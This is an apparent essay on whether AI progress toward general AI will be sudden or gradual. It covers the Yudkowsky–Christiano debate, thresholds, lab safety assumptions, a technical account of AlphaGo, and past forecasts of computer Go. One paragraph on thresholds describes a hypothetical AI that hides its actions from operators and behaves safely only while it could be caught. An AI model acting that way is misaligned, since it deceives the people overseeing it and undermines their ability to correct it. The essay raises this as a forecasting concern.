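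AI resembles this only in part. Spending on AI has grown over many years, and companies sell the intermediate products. The main disagreement is over whether AI has a counterpart to the new physics. People who expect a sudden change say that someone in 1800 could not have predicted the power of a bomb that worked like the Sun from the record of steam engines and telescopes, and would have had to study the physics. They say the effect of general AI likewise depends on how intelligence works, and that past inventions have little bearing on it. Defenders of gradual progress agree that knowledge of the mechanism should override the historical average, but they see no sign that a human brain does something different in kind from a large neural network, so they start from the average.

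The bomb also fits premise 4 poorly. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years later. Anyone who read the physics journals in 1939 could see that a weapon was conceivable. But from 1940, American physicists held back their papers on fission, so outsiders lost sight of the work as it became important.

### Apes and humans

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and their brains are built on much the same plan. Yet only humans have built reactors and gone to the Moon. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of its impact. If a small difference in brains once had such a large effect, a small improvement in AI could too.

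Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff, though still a weak one. Natural selection favors animals that survive and reproduce, and a chimpanzee doesn't have more offspring for being slightly better at science, so nothing pushed apes to become useful in the ways that people are. AI companies do pay for usefulness, so they would turn an AI at the chimpanzee stage into something valuable, and it would look nothing like a chimpanzee. AI Impacts adds that people may owe their success more to language and to sharing inventions in large groups than to individual brilliance. It isn't clear that humans were so far ahead of earlier apes at surviving and reproducing.

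Yudkowsky answers that the cause of the jump matters less than the fact that it was possible. Natural selection changed relatively few genes in an animal adapted to living as an ape, and the resulting brain could learn chemistry and engineering, which none of its ancestors had practised. So at least one small change in design has brought ability in many fields at once, and AI researchers might come across another.

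Christiano expects designers to find general ability early. If it is so valuable, they will accept a slow and expensive system to get it, and the first general AI will be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but says it doesn't provide years of warning. Someone can give a weak general system a hundred times more computing power, and it may already have skills that no early human had, such as writing software. I think the history of evolution can't settle this because it is a single case. It shows that such a step can happen, but not how often, or how long engineers would spend before and after it.

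According to AI Impacts, the argument from apes would be much stronger if there were evidence that individual humans, without their culture, are radically better than apes at some measurable mental skill. It would also be much stronger if brain size were clearly related to important abilities, since that would suggest that simply adding hardware brings large gains.

### A single simple algorithm

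Intelligence may be simple enough that a single idea separates today's systems from general AI, and finding it would make most of the remaining progress in one step. AI Impacts lists several reasons people believe this. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and some people find it conceivable that playing Go involves nearly all the mental steps that other intellectual work requires. Others suspect that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is already the simple idea. In that case the jump has already happened, and further progress has to wait for better hardware.

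AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused discontinuities, so expecting one here requires a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions. Christiano adds that successful AI applications have so far depended little on key insights and more on a lot of accumulated work. He asked for historical examples of a "secret sauce", a missing ingredient that suddenly makes everything work. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers, the transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models) and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 had shocked its field even after the first AlphaFold, and that most of its parts probably had precedents that only DeepMind knew how to combine.

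High-temperature superconductors are a clearer case of one discovery changing a field. Physicists understood the 1957 theory of superconductivity to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that limit, which was surprising given the theory but hardly above the trend in record temperatures. The large jump came a year later, when a related ceramic superconducted at over 90 kelvin. Physicists who took the first ceramic seriously had some warning of the second, while people who looked only at record temperatures had almost none.

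### When 95% of a technology has little effect

The premise that a slightly worse version of something has much of the same effect fails when the effect depends on crossing a threshold. Yudkowsky can't think of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, or of a digital currency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also points out that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, because trials and approval take most of the time. An AI that could get past those obstacles would have a very different effect.

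His most troubling example is concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to avoid suspicious behaviour, because they would catch it, but one that could hide everything would have no such reason. If AI systems ever plan this way, a small gain in ability could completely change their behaviour. The slightly less capable version would look safe and mislead the people observing it.

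Grace explains that two of the jumps in the table came from thresholds. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Over the next 16 years, aeroplanes gained speed and range without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When one crossed in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record reflected all of those gains in speed at once.

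The missile of 1957 was a similar case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts extremely fast. This threshold caused a sudden jump in one metric, but Grace notes that someone who watched rocket speeds catch up with aeroplane speeds could have forecast it.

That sort of warning requires knowing where the threshold is. People knew the width of the Atlantic, but nobody knows how capable an AI has to be to do most of a scientist's job without help, or whether a particular test measures how close AI is to that point.

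Defenders of gradual progress have two replies besides the economic one about guns, in which a known threshold attracts spending until the gain is no longer cheap. AI Impacts argues first that there is no single human level to pass, because people differ a great deal in skill and machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. Second, machines can help people before they replace them. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so a self-driving car that is finally safe enough for the road brings no sudden improvement in navigation. The same car may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles, though, and that might look like a sudden improvement in bicycle safety. AI Impacts admits that machines can't help people in advance with every skill, since a computer that reacts quickly but drives badly can't lend its speed to a human driver.

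Christiano also argued that if a world-ending AI could appear without warning, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear without warning in other fields. Yudkowsky again blamed regulation for the lack of such products, and thought it would not hold back a dangerous AI. This left them with few conflicting predictions to test. Christiano complained that if Yudkowsky's view did not rule out steady commercial progress beforehand, Yudkowsky could not claim that events had proved him right.

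### When people react late

The argument about competition assumes that investors and companies recognise a valuable opportunity, and the argument about warning assumes everybody else recognises a danger. Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss several cases that make both assumptions look optimistic. Covid-19 spread in waves that Yudkowsky considered locally quite predictable, yet governments kept to their usual procedures and did not rush to build more vaccine factories. He also doubted that disasters arrive in order of size. A disaster as big as the attacks of 11 September 2001 does not necessarily follow one a tenth as big the year before. When a smaller event does come first, the response to it may be disproportionately small. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people and did not change air travel or foreign policy in anything like the way the 2001 attacks did.

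Investors have strong financial reasons to react early, but they can still be late. The Chinese government locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The S&P 500 index of American shares reached a record high on 19 February, then lost about a third of its value in less than five weeks. Infections had been growing all along, and investors could have inferred most of what they learned in March from information available in January.

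One of Christiano's own predictions in the debate is a smaller example. In 2021 he expected AI spending to grow enormously, but he also expected competitors to erode the profits of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for AI. He predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and offered TSMC, which manufactures the chips, as a comparison. He had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and his other semiconductor shares rose 50%. Over the next few years Nvidia's shares rose far more than TSMC's. Christiano was right that AI spending would grow but wrong about one of the most important consequences, as were most investors, judging by Nvidia's share price in 2021.

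Warning is still possible, since some people did sell their shares in early February 2020. But premise 4 has to hold for the people who would act on the warning, and legislatures and regulators usually react later than stock markets. Late reactions also weaken the premise about competition, because when most investors misjudge an opportunity, whoever sees it first can make a large gain for little money.

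When Grace began collecting arguments for a jump in progress near general AI, she wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that she did not yet find any of them compelling. But many people who had thought about the question saw a substantial chance that one project would suddenly pull ahead, so she assumed she was probably missing something. She also thought a small group or an AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considered this less likely.

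### Laboratories that plan on continuity

Leading AI companies have built the assumption of gradual progress into their safety plans. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its technical approach to AGI safety lists "approximate continuity" among its working assumptions. The company expects no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If that is right, its researchers can test a safety method on each new model and find any flaws before models become much more capable.

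This assumption relates progress to inputs, not to time. The same paper allows for AI systems that speed up AI research. Research effort would then grow faster, and progress that would otherwise take a few years might take months. DeepMind's researchers could still see every intermediate model, but they would have less time to study each one, and a government that needs two years to pass a law might get no useful warning.

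In its 2025 account of how it thinks about safety, OpenAI said it used to picture the arrival of AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. That view led it to treat weak systems with great caution, and in 2019 it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it plans to release them step by step and learn from how people use and misuse each one.

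Releasing systems in steps can make premise 4 more likely to hold, because the public gets to try the slightly worse version. But outsiders still see less than the company's staff do, and they see even less if the company keeps its best system for its own research.

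## Known ingredients and predictable breakthroughs

Even when a company hides its best system, outsiders can often read about the methods behind it. Nearly every part of AlphaGo had a published precedent. If breakthroughs usually consist of known parts, someone who follows the research might predict one before anyone builds it. AlphaGo is a good test of this idea because DeepMind explained how the program worked and measured how much each part contributed.

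### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A neural network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs are good. AlphaGo's policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. It is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board, as image-recognition networks do with a photograph. Silver and colleagues trained it on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS. For each position s in which the human played move a, training adjusted the weights σ to make that move more probable:

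Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gives to the move. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The most accurate version predicted the human move in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group.

A network trained this way imitates people, including their mistakes. DeepMind therefore made a copy and had it play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. The result z was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the copy's weights ρ changed according to

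Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

The only new term is z, the result of the game, which makes moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. A lost game can contain good moves, which are then wrongly made less probable, but such errors tend to average out over many games. After one day of self-play, the copy beat the original network more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move. The best earlier network had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

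The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. This network was almost as accurate as playing games out with the improved policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

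During a match, Monte Carlo tree search combined these networks. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree of possible continuations. At each position s it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result so far of simulations that tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. DeepMind set the constant c to 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high P(s,a) but that the search has rarely tried.

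Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position. Move A has a probability of 40% and 79 tries, while move B has a probability of 5% and 4 tries. Both have an average result of 0.1. A's bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 10/80 = 0.25, and B's is 5 × 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.5, so the next simulation tries B. If A gets no further tries, the two bonuses become equal once B has nine tries, and after that the search favors the move with the better results.

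When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a rollout, a very fast game played to the end, gives a result z. The rollouts use a cruder move predictor that is right only 24% of the time but takes 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. The program combines the two numbers as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ = ½

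AlphaGo then updates the average value, Q, of every move along the path. When its time is up, it plays the move the search tried most often.

### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and held a tournament between the resulting versions, all running on a single machine with five seconds per move. In versions without the policy network, a simpler pattern-based predictor replaced it in the search.

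| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts, no value network | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network, no rollouts | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts, no policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, without any search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs in the tournament, had ratings of 1,929 and 1,888. AlphaGo exceeded both ratings with any two of its three main parts, but fell short of both with only one.

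The second row is the most relevant to whether AlphaGo was predictable. That version uses a network trained on human games to guide a tree search, and judges positions by rollouts. It was 487 points stronger than Crazy Stone, about half of the complete program's 961-point lead. DeepMind had published an early form of this design in 2014, so a reader of that paper already had the outline of a program that could achieve about half the lead, given DeepMind's engineering and hardware. The rest depended on the value network, which nobody had published in this form.

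AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, which only imitated people, than with the version improved through self-play. This would have been especially hard to guess, since the self-play version was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues think the original network worked better in the search because people consider a varied range of promising moves, whereas self-play concentrates on the single best one. They used the self-play version only to produce games for training the value network.

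### Where the parts came from

The references in DeepMind's paper make it possible to date most of the ingredients.

| Ingredient | Precedent | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a network according to wins and losses | General learning rule | 1992 |
| Neural network that learns from self-play | Backgammon | by 1994 |
| Convolutional network for Go | Predicting final territory | 1994 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Go | 2006 |
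| Learned move predictor that guides the search | Crazy Stone | 2007 |
| Selection rule that uses prior probabilities | General search problems | 2011 |
| Large convolutional network on graphics processors | Recognising images | 2012 |
| Deep convolutional network that predicts expert moves | Go | 2014 |

Tree search made the largest difference before AlphaGo. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) reported that Monte Carlo simulation had "revolutionised" the performance of Go programs. David Silver later led the work on AlphaGo.

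Neural networks for Go were disappointing for much longer. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the 1994 network beat only a very simple program, and that a more sophisticated one from 1996 reached about 13 kyu, the level of a casual player, on the full board. A 2008 network predicted 34.6% of expert moves but couldn't play at any reasonable level. These networks were small, usually with a single hidden layer between input and output.

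Two groups showed in December 2014 that larger networks were much better at predicting expert Go moves. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) of the University of Edinburgh predicted 44.4% of expert moves in one collection of games and 41.1% in another. Maddison and colleagues, half of them at DeepMind, predicted 55% with a 12-layer network, which was about as accurate as a 6 dan player on their team.

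Maddison and colleagues also reported results suggesting that further progress would be easy. They tested networks of different sizes against GnuGo, an older program that did not use Monte Carlo search. A small three-layer network won 3% of games and the 12-layer network won 97%. The largest networks did almost as well on new games as on their training games, so the researchers concluded that larger ones could probably do better. They then combined the network with tree search, and this version beat the network alone in 87% of games.

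The human games were also available to others. DeepMind and Facebook both trained on game records from the KGS server. Graphics processors were ordinary commercial products, though few Go programmers could afford dozens of them.

AlphaGo's main innovation was the value network. Earlier Go programs with learned evaluations used simple sums of features or small networks. DeepMind also showed that self-play could greatly improve a deep network that had started by imitating people, and it made slow networks work inside a fast search by running them in parallel on separate processors. On the eve of the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage added in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that some parts of the search still used hand-written knowledge of Go, so the program was less general than much of the press coverage suggested.

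### Facebook's darkforest and Zen19X

Researchers at Facebook combined these parts too. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes their program, darkforest, which first appeared on KGS in August 2015. They trained later versions to predict the next three moves instead of one. Accuracy figures alone showed little of the improvement over DeepMind's 2014 network. Darkforest's network was only about two percentage points more accurate, but its best version won 73% of games against Pachi at a strong setting, compared with 11% for DeepMind's.

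Without any search, that version held a steady 3 dan rank on KGS. With tree search and 44 graphics processors, it reached 5 dan, which Tian and Zhu considered level with the best Go programs other than AlphaGo. It still evaluated positions with rollouts rather than a value network. It also had trouble with local fights, because the search considered only the network's top few moves and sometimes missed the one that would save a group of stones.

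In a computer Go tournament on 10 January 2016, an enlarged version called darkfmcts3 came third, behind Zen and DolBaram. Tian and Zhu blame a bug in its time management for the loss to Zen and say it would otherwise have won the tournament. The results in *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016) make this less certain. The program also lost to DolBaram on time, and beating Zen would only have brought it level with DolBaram at six wins each.

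Zen was a commercial program by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima. Brundage reports that an experimental version, Zen19X, briefly ranked around 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, apparently because it had started to use neural networks. DeepMind announced its victory over Fan Hui the same month. According to American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016), a successor called Deep Zen Go used the same deep learning system as AlphaGo and had reached 9 dan and the top of the KGS rankings by September.

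These projects are good evidence that Go programs would soon have improved a lot without DeepMind, but weaker evidence that one would have beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016. Facebook had one or two people working on darkforest, while Brundage puts DeepMind's team at 15 to 20. Zen reached 9 dan only after DeepMind had published its method, so Zen's progress partly shows how quickly others can copy a breakthrough once they know it works.

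### The case that AlphaGo was predictable

The day after DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, a researcher who had spent two semesters on Monte Carlo tree search called it very impressive but not surprising. He compared research to breaking through a thick wall. People chip away at it for years and gradually build better tools, until one group combines them and gets through. Reporters describe only the last blow, so outsiders think the hole appeared by magic. In his view, it had been clear since December 2014 that the way through was to combine a powerful move predictor with tree search without making the program too slow.

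This fits what Maddison and colleagues had published, and the tournament between AlphaGo's versions suggests that the combination added hundreds of Elo points. But the same researcher admitted that the paper had surprised him by showing how much stronger self-play made the network on its own. He had assumed that all the improvement came from better search. Even someone who knew the main parts had missed an important reason for the result. He also wrote after the announcement, so his account is not a forecast.

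A 2012 textbook on reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error, avoids that problem. Its closing chapter explained that reinforcement learning methods did not work well for Go because it was so hard to represent and learn who was winning. It called for new ones that could estimate this accurately and still run quickly. DeepMind's value network did this less than four years later.

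The textbook correctly identified the missing part, which most forecasts fail to do, but it did not explain how to build it. Its examples were chess programs that used simple linear formulas, whereas the solution for Go was a deep neural network. The textbook also gave no date, and a reader in 2012 could reasonably have expected the problem to last for decades.

Brundage cites a report from a meeting of game-AI experts about a year before AlphaGo, where people generally agreed that Google or another large organisation could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. He also thinks the project only became worthwhile around 2015, when the hardware was good enough. If both points are right, an outsider most needed to know whether a rich company had decided to try.

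### Why the ingredients did not give a date

A list of ingredients can show that a breakthrough is possible, but the time between the last ingredient and the breakthrough varies widely. By 2007, programmers had self-play, convolutional networks for Go, tree search and learned move predictors. Anyone who declared the list complete that year would have waited eight years for AlphaGo to beat Fan Hui, because large networks were still too slow to train. Waiting for the December 2014 papers would have left only ten months' warning.

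Outsiders also could not see how much effort was going into the problem. They knew that Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million according to course notes from the University of Alberta, and they could read DeepMind's first Go paper, which had four authors. They did not know that the work would grow into a project with 20 authors and access to more than a thousand processors. Once the design was settled, training AlphaGo's main networks took only about a month on 50 graphics processors, too little time for most outsiders to notice.

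Hindsight makes the list of ingredients look more obvious than it was. Suppose researchers have 20 promising methods and suspect that three of them would work well together. There are 1,140 ways to choose three, and after one combination succeeds, people remember those three methods and forget the other 17. DeepMind left several techniques that were common in Go programs out of AlphaGo, including opening books and a shortcut that shares statistics between similar positions. A forecaster in 2014 would have had good reason to list them.

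Even AlphaGo used some ingredients that turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero beat it without human games or rollouts, and learned by training its network on the moves that its search preferred. Tian and Zhu had suggested something similar in early 2016, in the revised version of their paper. They proposed updating the network whenever the search chose a different move from the one the network had recommended. The idea was public more than a year and a half before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, but it was one of several suggestions in a closing paragraph, with no indication that it would matter most.

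### Rutherford, Szilard, Wright and Fermi

The best-known example of an expert missing a breakthrough comes from nuclear physics. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* in London. Soon afterwards, he realised that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the process would grow by itself.

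People often use this story to show how quickly confident dismissals can become outdated. It also shows that someone can have the right idea and still know little about when it will work. Rutherford was right about the methods known at the time, which used far more energy than they released. Szilard had found a better method but did not know which element would work. He spent years on the wrong ones, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep his patent secret. The discovery of fission in Berlin that same month pointed to uranium.

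Yudkowsky has used two other cases to argue that even the people who make a breakthrough may think it is decades away. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In early 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. He led the team that produced one in December 1942.

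The two cases support Yudkowsky's claim to different degrees. Wright was badly wrong, but he had reason to be pessimistic. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than published tables predicted, and they didn't find out why until they tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel that autumn. Fermi put the chance at 10%, and things with a 10% chance do happen. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not a remote possibility if people may die of it. Szilard thought the chance was much higher, but he had no more data than Fermi.

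Yudkowsky cites a psychology experiment in which smoke entered a room. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but students who sat with calm companions mostly did nothing. He thinks a fire alarm helps mainly because it lets everyone react without looking foolish, and that general AI will have no such alarm. Published ingredients are more like the smoke, because specialists may notice them and still wait to see whether other specialists are worried.

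These stories share a bias, because people retell forecasts that were spectacularly wrong. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within twenty years. Scientists already knew the fuel and the main ways of confining it, yet seventy years later no fusion power station was supplying electricity. A fair sample would include inventions that arrived early, late and not at all, but nobody seems to have assembled one for technologies whose ingredients were already public.

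### The dispute over general AI's ingredients

AI researchers disagree about whether the methods for general AI already exist. Some leaders of AI companies think they largely do. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for years that computing power, data and longer training matter more than clever new methods. In January 2026 he wrote that if the trend of the past decade continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Both men raise money on the promise of this technology, so their confidence alone is weak evidence.

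Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, thinks language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate because these models write one word or word fragment at a time. If each step has a probability e of making a fatal error, the chance that an answer of n steps is correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 500 steps, this chance is less than 1%. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them, and both assumptions can fail for models that check and revise their work.

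LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. The total is roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He wants AI systems to learn from video and other sensory data how the world responds to actions, and then use that knowledge to plan. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company that works on this approach, so he has a stake in its success.

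Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts about relying on scale. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But current approaches change, as they did in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced a language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Language models and reinforcement learning were both years old by then, and people can reasonably disagree about whether combining them was a new idea.

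Demis Hassabis takes a position between these views. In 2025 and 2026 he said that AGI would probably require greater scale and one or two more breakthroughs comparable in importance to the transformer or AlphaGo. He said that memory, long-term planning and the ability to keep learning after training all needed work. He has also said that DeepMind divides its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas.

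General AI still needs important ideas, but that may not be reassuring, because the history of Go does not clearly show how long such ideas take to find. Researchers had described the difficulty of judging Go positions by 2002, 13 years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. That win came less than four years after the 2012 textbook and ten months after DeepMind's first paper on predicting Go moves.

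## What experts and forecasters expected of computer Go

The published techniques that went into AlphaGo did not show when a computer would master Go, but people had been guessing the date since the 1990s. The table compares their guesses with AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016. Some people meant beating a top professional and others meant playing better than any human, but the match is a fair test of both kinds of guess.

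| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Basis | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s onwards | David Levy, former Scottish chess champion | World-champion level in about 2035 | Strong players can't explain their judgment to programmers | 19 years too late |
| July 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | A hundred years, maybe longer | Weakness of existing programs | At least 81 years too late |
| October 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | Possible within ten years | Calculation of the computing power needed | None on the date, but wrong about the method |
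| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Four years | Past growth in programs' strength | One year too early |
| March 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | Maybe ten years | Personal judgment | 8 years too late |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | About a decade | Gain of one dan a year | 8 years too late |
| July 2014 | Developers of the Go program Fuego | Eventually | Success of Monte Carlo search | No date to check |
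| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, games researcher | Five years at most | Personal judgment | None |
| About early 2015 | Meeting of game-AI researchers | Faster if a large organisation made a concerted effort | Group discussion | No date to check |

### Why the dates differed so much

Hut made his hundred-year guess in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Deep Blue had won mainly by blind, high-speed search, and David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told the newspaper that this was useless in Go. The same journalist quoted Hut again nearly twenty years later, in The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (2016). Hut worked on stars, so his guess is poor evidence of what computer Go specialists believed.

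Levy is a more interesting case because he had forecast chess so well. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years, and won. He later named 1997 as the year a program would first beat a reigning world champion, which was correct. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, which he wrote a month before the Lee Sedol match, Levy explained why he had expected Go to take until about 2035. Strong players often say that one side has "better shape" but can't define or measure it. Levy concluded that programmers who couldn't get this knowledge out of experts would make slow progress. AlphaGo avoided the problem by learning from the experts' moves, which nobody had to explain. Levy also admitted that he hadn't anticipated Hassabis's decision to take on Go.

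Hsu had the opposite view of brute force. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he calculated that by 2017 a Go machine could search a million times as fast as Deep Blue, which had examined 200 million positions a second. A single 2007 chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, connecting 480 of them would add at least another factor of 100, and ten years of improvement in chips would add a third. Hsu thought this would be enough to search Go as deeply as Deep Blue had searched chess, provided the program stored and reused its analysis of local fights.

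Hsu's date was right, but AlphaGo did not need anything close to that speed, since it examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Hsu also doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part in beating the best players. His reasons would not have helped anyone recognise AlphaGo's approach as promising, which shows the risk of judging forecasters by their dates alone. He was also promoting his own research at Microsoft, and he claimed only that such a machine could be built.

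Yamashita and Bostrom both extended the trend in playing strength, but Yamashita arrived at 2015 and Bostrom at about 2024. Brundage notes that progress, measured by the highest rank any program had reached on KGS, slowed after Yamashita made his forecast. If Yamashita had repeated the calculation in early 2015, he would probably have predicted a later date and been less accurate. Bostrom's projection in *Superintelligence* was conditional. He wrote that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept gaining one dan a year.

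Coulom gave his estimate at a tournament in Tokyo, where Crazy Stone had just beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. When a journalist asked how long it would take a machine to win without a handicap, he answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions.

*Go-bot* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), by the developers of the Go program Fuego, reported that the rapid progress Monte Carlo methods had brought since about 2005 had slowed in the past few years. Fuego had beaten a top professional without a handicap in 2009, but on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. The developers believed that programs would eventually match the best players on the full board too, but they gave no date. They thought it best to rely on random games instead of evaluating positions, and they reported that programs meant to learn any game by playing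 themselves had not been effective. Less than two years later, AlphaGo beat Lee with the help of a value network that evaluated positions and had learned from self-play, so the next advance came from methods the developers had not favored.

Bowling's forecast of five years at most was the most accurate of the personal judgments. He had led the team that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, so he knew how quickly computers could master a game. But Brundage heard the forecast from him at a conference and published it only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. The account of the game-AI researchers' meeting was also published after that match. People tend to repeat old remarks that turned out to be strikingly right or wrong, so nine remembered forecasts are a poor sample of what the field expected.

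### What the forecasting sites measured

Two public websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, recorded probabilities before the results were known. Volunteers on Metaculus estimate the chance of future events, and the site combines their answers. Good Judgment Open works similarly and grew out of research on improving political forecasting.

The Metaculus question opened on 22 December 2015, while DeepMind was still keeping the win over Fan Hui secret, and asked whether an AI would beat a professionally ranked player in 2016. Some people remember an early forecast of about 20%, while Alexander, in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), gives 30%. After DeepMind announced the result, the forecast rose to about 90%. Alexander says it stopped short of 100% because people debated whether the match with Fan had been official enough to count. The match had also taken place in 2015, so under the question's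 wording AlphaGo still had to beat a ranked professional in 2016.

The site's scoring offers a way to check these memories. Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast as

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) lists 131 forecasters and an average score for the crowd of −4.4 over the ten weeks that the question was open. Somebody who had answered 50% throughout would have done slightly better.

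Suppose the crowd's forecast stayed at one figure for the 36 days before DeepMind's announcement and at 90% for the 34 days after it. A 90% forecast scores 85, so for the average to be −4.4, the earlier forecast must have scored about −89, which corresponds to a probability of 27%. If the crowd took several days to reach 90%, the earlier figure must have been a little higher. The score therefore fits Alexander's 30% better than 20%.

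A forecast of 27% for a single year is less pessimistic than it sounds. If the chance stays at 27% every year, a win becomes more likely than not after a little over two years. Someone who sees an even chance of a win within ten years should, again assuming a constant annual chance, give any one year about 7%. The Metaculus crowd was thus much more optimistic than Coulom had been, although its question was easier because a win against any professional would count.

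The second question, about Lee Sedol, was posted on Good Judgment Open on 2 February 2016, when the win over Fan was public. The crowd gave AlphaGo about 65% on 8 March, the day before the match, and had stayed near that figure for a month. Metaculus users gave 64%. The page for Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98% from 571 people, but the question closed on the morning of the third game, with AlphaGo leading 2–0, so that figure does not show what people expected before the match. The February forecasts may be slightly low, because one Good Judgment Open participant noticed that the answer could have been no if Lee had declined to play.

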